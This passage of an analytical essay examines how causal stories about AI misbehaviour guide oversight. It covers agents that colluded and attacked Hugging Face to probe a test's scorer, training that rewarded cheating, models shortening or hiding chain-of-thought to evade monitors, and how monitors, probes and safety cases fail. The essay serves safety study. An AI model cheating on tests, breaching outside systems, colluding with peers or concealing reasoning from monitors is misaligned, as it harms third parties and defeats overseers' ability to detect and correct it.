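| How did the agent carry out a complicated cheat? | A fairly secure reconstruction, if the agent needed to write down the steps |
| Did it get the answer improperly? | Often a good guess, even without a confession |
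| What would it do in a similar case? | A better prediction on average, with some serious errors |
| Why did it decide to cheat? | A hypothesis to test by changing the supposed reason |
| Did an easily absorbed hint influence it? | Very little, if the text doesn't mention one |

A realist can accept all of these inferences without calling the false report an explanation. If the text the agent wrote helped cause the edit, that fact is part of a true causal explanation, even if the text itself is false. An instrumentalist may be content with the average improvement in predictions, but still needs to know in which cases the improvement disappears, as it did for unusual mistakes. An interpretationist treats the stated reason as one piece of behaviour among many, and counts GPT-5.2's choice in the reversed dilemma as evidence against ascribing to it the principle it cited.

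The first inference is the most secure because a forward pass has a limited number of layers. Suppose that a cheat takes twelve steps, each depending on the one before, and that the agent can do at most four in a forward pass. It then needs at least three passes, and has to carry results forward through the text at least twice. It can lie about its motives in that text, but it has to include the results in some form to finish the cheat. It could disguise them in a code. METR failed to produce convincing disguises by prompting, which is encouraging but not decisive.

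A model that could do all twelve steps in one forward pass would not have to write any of them down. METR expects that models may eventually be able to do this on the tasks it is concerned about. Researchers would have to measure again what a later model can do without writing before relying on its chain of thought in the same way, even if the text reads just like its predecessor's.

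## Using causal stories in monitoring and oversight

People who oversee AI systems often have to act on a causal story before anyone knows whether it is true. How accurate the story needs to be depends on how they use it.

| Use | What the story must get right | An error that may do no harm |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing what to watch for | Which signs go with the behaviour wherever the monitor will run | The reason why they go together |
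| Diagnosing an incident | What made the difference on that occasion | Details that would not have changed the outcome |
| Choosing a remedy | What will happen if someone changes a particular factor | How the problem began |
| Justifying a decision to train or release | How the system will behave in conditions that nobody has tested | The system's motive, if the decision is safe under the rival stories too |

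People need only a good predictor to choose what to watch for. A sailor with a false theory of the weather can still take in sail when the barometer falls. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a similar case. Limited internal use of a model trained for long tasks revealed failures that the company's tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, then used the failures to design new tests and a monitor that examines whole runs. OpenAI could do this without knowing what had caused the failures.

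A diagnosis explains one past event, so a true generalisation can be the wrong diagnosis. For example, a coding agent may tend to edit tests when its fixes fail, but may have edited a particular test because it was following an instruction in a comment in the file.

To fix a problem, people need a causal story that correctly predicts what an intervention will do. The story can be wrong about how the problem began, since aspirin relieves headaches that weren't caused by a lack of aspirin. In the dispute over shutdown, a clear instruction made Gemini 2.5 Pro comply, whichever of the remaining explanations was correct. But a good predictor of a problem can be useless for fixing it, just as holding a barometer's needle still doesn't prevent a storm.

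### Diagnosing the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was measuring how well its models could attack software using ExploitGym, a set of tasks in which an agent must exploit one specified flaw and retrieve hidden data, called a flag, as proof. OpenAI meant the agents to work in isolation. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Around 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol.

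An early public explanation was that the agents wanted the answers. Fortune (2026) reported in July that they had searched Hugging Face's datasets for answers that would let them pass the test.

In August, METR judged instead that the attack seemed mainly motivated by a wish to understand how the test's scorer worked. The agents already had a way to produce the flags without exploiting the specified flaws. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym, and they believed that the scorer would read their transcripts and reject any flag obtained in the wrong way. OpenAI had not in fact set up that check. Agents that only wanted the flags could have submitted them and stopped, so METR's story explains why they went on to attack, which the simpler story leaves puzzling.

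Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI. They had more than 70,000 messages and files from the agents and about 1,300 transcripts, including chains of thought. This was far too much to read, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse it. In one analysis, it labelled the reasons that 100 agents expressed when they joined the attack, during the busiest hour for joining. An agent could have several reasons, and these were among the labels:

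| Apparent reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Access to the scorer or information about it | 97 |
| A solution to the task, or records of other runs | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or login details | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

These counts give little reason to prefer one story over the other, since at least 86 of the agents must have had both of the top two reasons. When GPT-5.6 Sol picked a main motive for each agent, it chose understanding or reaching the scorer for about 60% of them, and getting solutions or records of other runs for about 30%. METR adds that the two motives were often hard to separate, because an agent might want the records for some purpose other than finding a solution.

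METR acknowledges weaknesses in this evidence. The investigators had no time to check the labels carefully. Their analysis agents made errors that went unnoticed for some time, and often uncritically adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript they were reading. GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part in the attack, and METR could not rule out that it had misled the investigators.

The evidence also consists largely of what the agents wrote, and the investigators could not test METR's explanation on the main model. They could have tested it by telling new agents, truthfully, that the scorer checks only the flag. If the explanation is right, most of them should submit the flag and leave Hugging Face alone. But OpenAI had cut off access to the research model after the incident, and told METR that its own researchers could not use it either. METR's conclusion is therefore fairly good evidence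 of what the agents were trying to do, but weaker evidence of what would have stopped them.

Some of the agents' behaviour is hard to explain by a simple desire for a high score. Several risked failing their own tasks to gather information about the scorer for others. Many thought the scorer would reject their work anyway, so they had little to lose, but their reasoning also mentioned helping their peers. If that motive was real, a developer who removed only the incentive to cheat might find that agents still joined in to help each other.

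### What OpenAI's report adds

OpenAI also published a technical report on the incident in August, with a different emphasis. It says the agents tried to cheat by finding solutions online, although it also describes attempts to fool the scorer. OpenAI looked for the origin of the behaviour in training, which METR's investigation did not cover.

In one training task, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It gained access to the original, copied it and received a reward. OpenAI reviewed chains of thought from past training and found that this kind of cheating had become more common over the runs that contributed to the incident. Attempts to probe the surrounding systems also increased during one of the runs. These increases support the story that training rewarded the behaviour, but the evidence is still correlational. Repeating part of the training without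 those rewards would be a stronger test.

OpenAI also blames the conditions of the test, including impossible tasks, models that rarely gave up and messages from other agents. No model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board. An unsolved task was therefore about

(0.93 / 198) / (0.07 / 700) ≈ 47

times as likely as any other to come up there. But agents were also more likely to join the board the longer they worked, and hard tasks keep agents working for longer. Giving some agents impossible tasks with a short time limit would help to separate the two influences.

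Both reports can be largely right, since METR's is about what goal the agents were pursuing in July and much of OpenAI's is about how they had learned to pursue it. The points on which they agree are less well confirmed than they seem, because OpenAI drew partly on METR's investigation. The Decoder reports that METR wants full investigations to establish whether particular training runs reinforced the misbehaviour and whether the developer's remedies would address the causes. METR's investigation of this incident covered neither question.

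### Which remedies followed

OpenAI's remedies depend on different parts of the story, and some hardly depend on it at all.

| Remedy | What it assumes | If the assumption is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Cut research systems off from the internet | The barriers hold | Agents can still reach outside systems |
| Monitor chains of thought and actions, and alert staff | Misbehaviour leaves visible signs | Quiet incidents continue |
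| Discourage unsafe behaviour during reinforcement learning | Rewards in training helped cause it | The behaviour may persist |
| Train agents to resist messages from unverified sources | Other agents' messages drew them in | Agents may still cheat alone |

Isolation is the most robust of these remedies because it works whether an agent is trying to get answers, the scorer's code or its peers' approval. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says the company now considers it responsible to train frontier models (the most capable ones) only if they have no live internet access.

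OpenAI also tested an intervention in preliminary experiments, giving agents the instructions and supporting software from Codex, its coding product. Their tendency to break into systems outside the task could then fall to less than 1% of its previous level. This is a good reason to use the Codex set-up in research, but it doesn't show that the lack of that set-up caused the incident. It also doesn't show whether the instructions or the software mattered, because OpenAI changed both together.

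OpenAI claims that its current system for monitoring chains of thought would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. This is plausible, though the company expanded the system after learning what the incident looked like. An alarm also helps only if someone interprets it correctly. On 27 June, a security tool had flagged unusual activity, which responders traced to an ExploitGym test whose agents were using an improvised message board. The staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the test.

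Under the new rules, OpenAI expects teams to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alarm is false, so they no longer need a diagnosis before acting.

Another possible remedy is to give agents a way to report problems. METR found only three to six agents that considered alerting a person or reporting the activity outside the group. None did, and some reasoned that they had no way to. In *ImpossibleBench*, a similar option helped much more with some models than with others, so developers would have to test this remedy on each model.

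### Choosing between two monitors

Suppose that a developer can run only one of two monitors. A targeted monitor, which looks for interference with scorers, catches 95% of the incidents that involve a scorer but only 10% of others. A general monitor catches 60% of all incidents. If agents pursue the score, 80% of future incidents will involve a scorer. Under a rival explanation, in which agents pursue anything that might be useful, only 20% will. These numbers are invented.

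| Story | Caught by the targeted monitor | Caught by the general monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Agents are after the score | 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 10% = 78% | 60% |
| Agents pursue anything useful | 0.2 × 95% + 0.8 × 10% = 27% | 60% |

Let p be the developer's credence in the first story, which means the probability that the developer gives it. The share of incidents that the targeted monitor can expect to catch is

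0.78p + 0.27(1 − p) = 0.27 + 0.51p

This is more than 0.60 only if p is above about 65%, so a story can be more likely than not and still be a poor basis for choosing the monitor. If incidents that don't involve a scorer do twice as much harm, the developer needs a credence of about 90%.

The developer could also make this choice without any story about motives, because it depends only on the share of future incidents that will involve a scorer. The targeted monitor is better if that share is above about 59%.

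METR's figure of 60% is the share of agents, in a sample from one attack, whose main motive seemed to be the scorer. It doesn't measure the share of future incidents that will involve a scorer or the developer's credence in the first story, so it can't be used here to choose between the monitors. The targeted monitor would be slightly better, catching 61%, if 60% of future incidents involved a scorer, but the general monitor would be better if 60% were the developer's credence in the first story.

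The same numbers show what a better diagnosis is worth. At a credence of 50%, the developer should choose the general monitor, which catches 60% of incidents. If an investigation could first establish which story is true, the developer could expect to catch

0.5 × 78% + 0.5 × 60% = 69%

### How acting on a story can make it false

The calculation so far treats the agents' behaviour as fixed, but a monitor can change it. The risk is greatest when developers train a system against the monitor, for example by penalising every run that sets off an alarm. The system can avoid the penalty by stopping the behaviour the monitor is meant to catch, or by keeping that behaviour and losing only the sign the monitor detects. The second outcome is a case of Goodhart's law, and fewer alarms don't show which of the two has happened.

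Suppose that 10% of runs involve cheating, and that the sign appears in 90% of those runs and in 1% of honest ones. Two quite different results of training would look the same to someone counting alarms:

| | Runs with cheating | Cheats that show the sign | Runs flagged | Cheating among unflagged runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 10% | 90% | 9.9% | 1.1% |
| The behaviour becomes rare | 1% | 90% | 1.9% | 0.1% |
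| Only the sign becomes rare | 10% | 10% | 1.9% | 9.2% |

If only the sign has become rare, about one unflagged run in eleven involves cheating, so the absence of an alarm is much less reassuring than it was. A check that played no part in the training can distinguish this case from one in which cheating itself has become rare. People who carefully inspected 500 unflagged runs would expect to find about 46 cheats in the first case, but probably none or one in the second.

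Developers can reduce the problem by keeping some signs out of training. METR reports that OpenAI tries to avoid training on chains of thought by keeping them from the automated graders that decide rewards. The July incident is slight evidence that this helps. Many agents were interested in making their recorded actions look legitimate to the scorer but did not seem interested in disguising their reasoning. METR suggests that training may have taught them not to worry about scorers reading their reasoning, but says they could also have got the idea from the ExploitGym paper or from general knowledge.

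Keeping chains of thought from graders does not fully protect monitoring. If developers keep adjusting the training until the alarms stop, they may still select for models that show fewer warning signs. Some remedies avoid penalising warning signs. Inoculation prompting, for example, changes what the training examples imply about the model's character.

A sign can also change without further training once a model knows that someone is looking for it. Gizmodo quotes OpenAI's finding that telling GPT-6 Astra about a monitor could make the model shorten its chain of thought disproportionately.

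### The decline in GPT-6 Astra's monitorability

OpenAI defines monitorability as how reliably monitors can detect mistakes or unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, its *Safety overview* (2026) reported that Astra was less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra was less likely to write anything incriminating in its chain of thought and better able to control what it wrote there. It sometimes avoided detection when OpenAI pushed it to do so. OpenAI found no evidence that Astra was concealing its reasoning in ordinary-looking text.

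OpenAI also judged Astra to be better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol, meaning it behaved more as its developers intended. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 of the company's coding tasks, Astra received roughly half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour.

These two findings complicate each other. Leaving false alarms aside,

rate of flags = rate of misbehaviour × share of misbehaviour detected

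The rate of flags would halve if the model misbehaved half as often, or if the monitor caught half as much of its misbehaviour. If the flags depended heavily on the chain of thought, lower monitorability could account for part of the drop. OpenAI has other evidence of improvement, including tests in which Astra was less likely to take destructive actions such as losing data or making unauthorised transactions. An examiner can check for those without reading the model's reasoning. A real improvement is therefore likely, though its size is uncertain.

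OpenAI was still investigating why monitorability had fallen. The Stack quotes OpenAI's Tomek Korbak as saying that chain-of-thought monitoring "has no good substitute now". The right remedy depends on the cause. If training pressure has affected the chain of thought, removing that pressure might reverse the trend. But METR's chain-of-thought study suggests that a more capable model may need to write less down. In that case the problem will probably grow, and monitors will need other signs.

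### Probes for deception

OpenAI concluded that the results made it important to develop ways of auditing a model that go beyond its chain of thought. One candidate is a probe for a trait such as deception. Researchers record a model's activations while it gives answers that they have labelled deceptive or honest, then fit a simple formula that separates the two, such as

score = w · h + b

where h stands for the activations, w for the weight given to each and b for a constant. An auditor can then inspect the answers with high scores, even if the model has written nothing about its intentions.

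A probe only needs to predict well to be useful for choosing what to inspect. Suppose one answer in 1,000 is deceptive, and the probe flags 90% of deceptive answers and 1% of honest ones. A flag from the probe raises the probability that an answer is deceptive from 0.1% to about 8%. If the answer is also flagged by a monitor that reads the text and is 20 times as likely to flag a deceptive answer as an honest one, the probability rises to about 64%. This assumes that the probe and the monitor make mistakes independently, which they wouldn't if, say, both flagged stories about liars.

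Internal signs may also give early warning of misalignment, as the "toxic persona" feature did in GPT-4o when behavioural tests still showed none. Auditors could measure such signs in successive versions of a model during training and investigate any increase.

Goodfire, an interpretability company, is due to carry out related work inside OpenAI. In November 2026, OpenAI signed agreements with four independent assessors. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, a blog post by Zvi Mowshowitz, reports that Goodfire's researchers will analyse model internals, mainly to monitor and debug training runs.

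A high score from a deception probe shows only that the activations resemble those in examples researchers labelled deceptive, which is not enough for a diagnosis. Google DeepMind's work on deception detectors showed how hard it is to be sure of such labels, and a probe trained on models acting out lies may respond to the acting rather than to deception. To support the claim that an agent edited a file to deceive the programmer, researchers would need to change the relevant activations and see whether the agent still made the edit.

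Suppressing the pattern may not stop the deception either, since it might remove only what the probe can detect. If developers trained a model to keep its probe score low, it could still deceive without the probe detecting it. The same could happen if they trained the model to keep signs of deception out of its chain of thought.

### Safety cases

A decision to train or release a model requires an argument that other people can examine. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries have long used safety cases.

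OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, argued that structured safety documentation should be required before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. It described full safety cases as a goal, and accepted that they are hard to make as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power. The July incident shows why release is too late to make the first safety argument, because OpenAI never intended to release the research model that did most of the damage.

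OpenAI had already put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold in August. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* quotes the company's aim to "establish more evidence of alignment before proceeding". By November, OpenAI said it had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model moved to each new stage.

Withholding a model can require much less understanding of its behaviour than releasing it. *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, also by Mowshowitz, quotes a Wall Street Journal report on OpenAI's decision to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra. In tests, the model was more deceptive about what it had done and more inclined to act without permission. OpenAI could act on these results without knowing what caused them. Good results would not have justified release so easily, because the model might have behaved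 well only in tests, and OpenAI would have needed a reason to expect the good behaviour to continue.

Apollo Research, another of the four independent assessors, will examine several such reasons. According to Mowshowitz, it will assess whether:

- training gave models no incentive for subversion, which means covertly working against their developers' intentions
- demanding tests fail to bring out subversion
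- models have not attempted subversion during internal use
- the reasoning behind subversion would be detectable.

A clean record in internal use is reassuring only if monitors would have noticed an attempt. If models had made three attempts and monitors had a 90% chance of detecting each one, all three would go undetected 0.1% of the time. If the chance were only 10%, all three would go undetected 73% of the time.

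Safety cases also tend to rely on several layers of protection, so that one can catch what another misses. The layers provide less protection than they seem to if they depend on the same causal story. Suppose that two monitors each miss 2% of incidents if models write down their plans and 80% if they don't, and that there is a 10% chance that they don't. Each monitor then misses 9.8% of incidents on average. Multiplying the two averages suggests that only about 1% will get past both, but the correct figure is

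0.9 × 0.02² + 0.1 × 0.8² ≈ 6.4%

because both monitors do badly when models stop writing down their plans. A barrier that works whether or not they do would add more protection than a third monitor of the same kind.

OpenAI has since proposed making monitorability a condition of further progress. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek news report from December, describes a plan under which companies would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before their models crossed set levels of capability. The criteria for the first level would focus on monitorability, because OpenAI finds that monitoring becomes harder as models become more capable. The levels would be based mainly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. OpenAI has published its models' perplexity values, but they come from its internal code and outsiders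 can't verify them.
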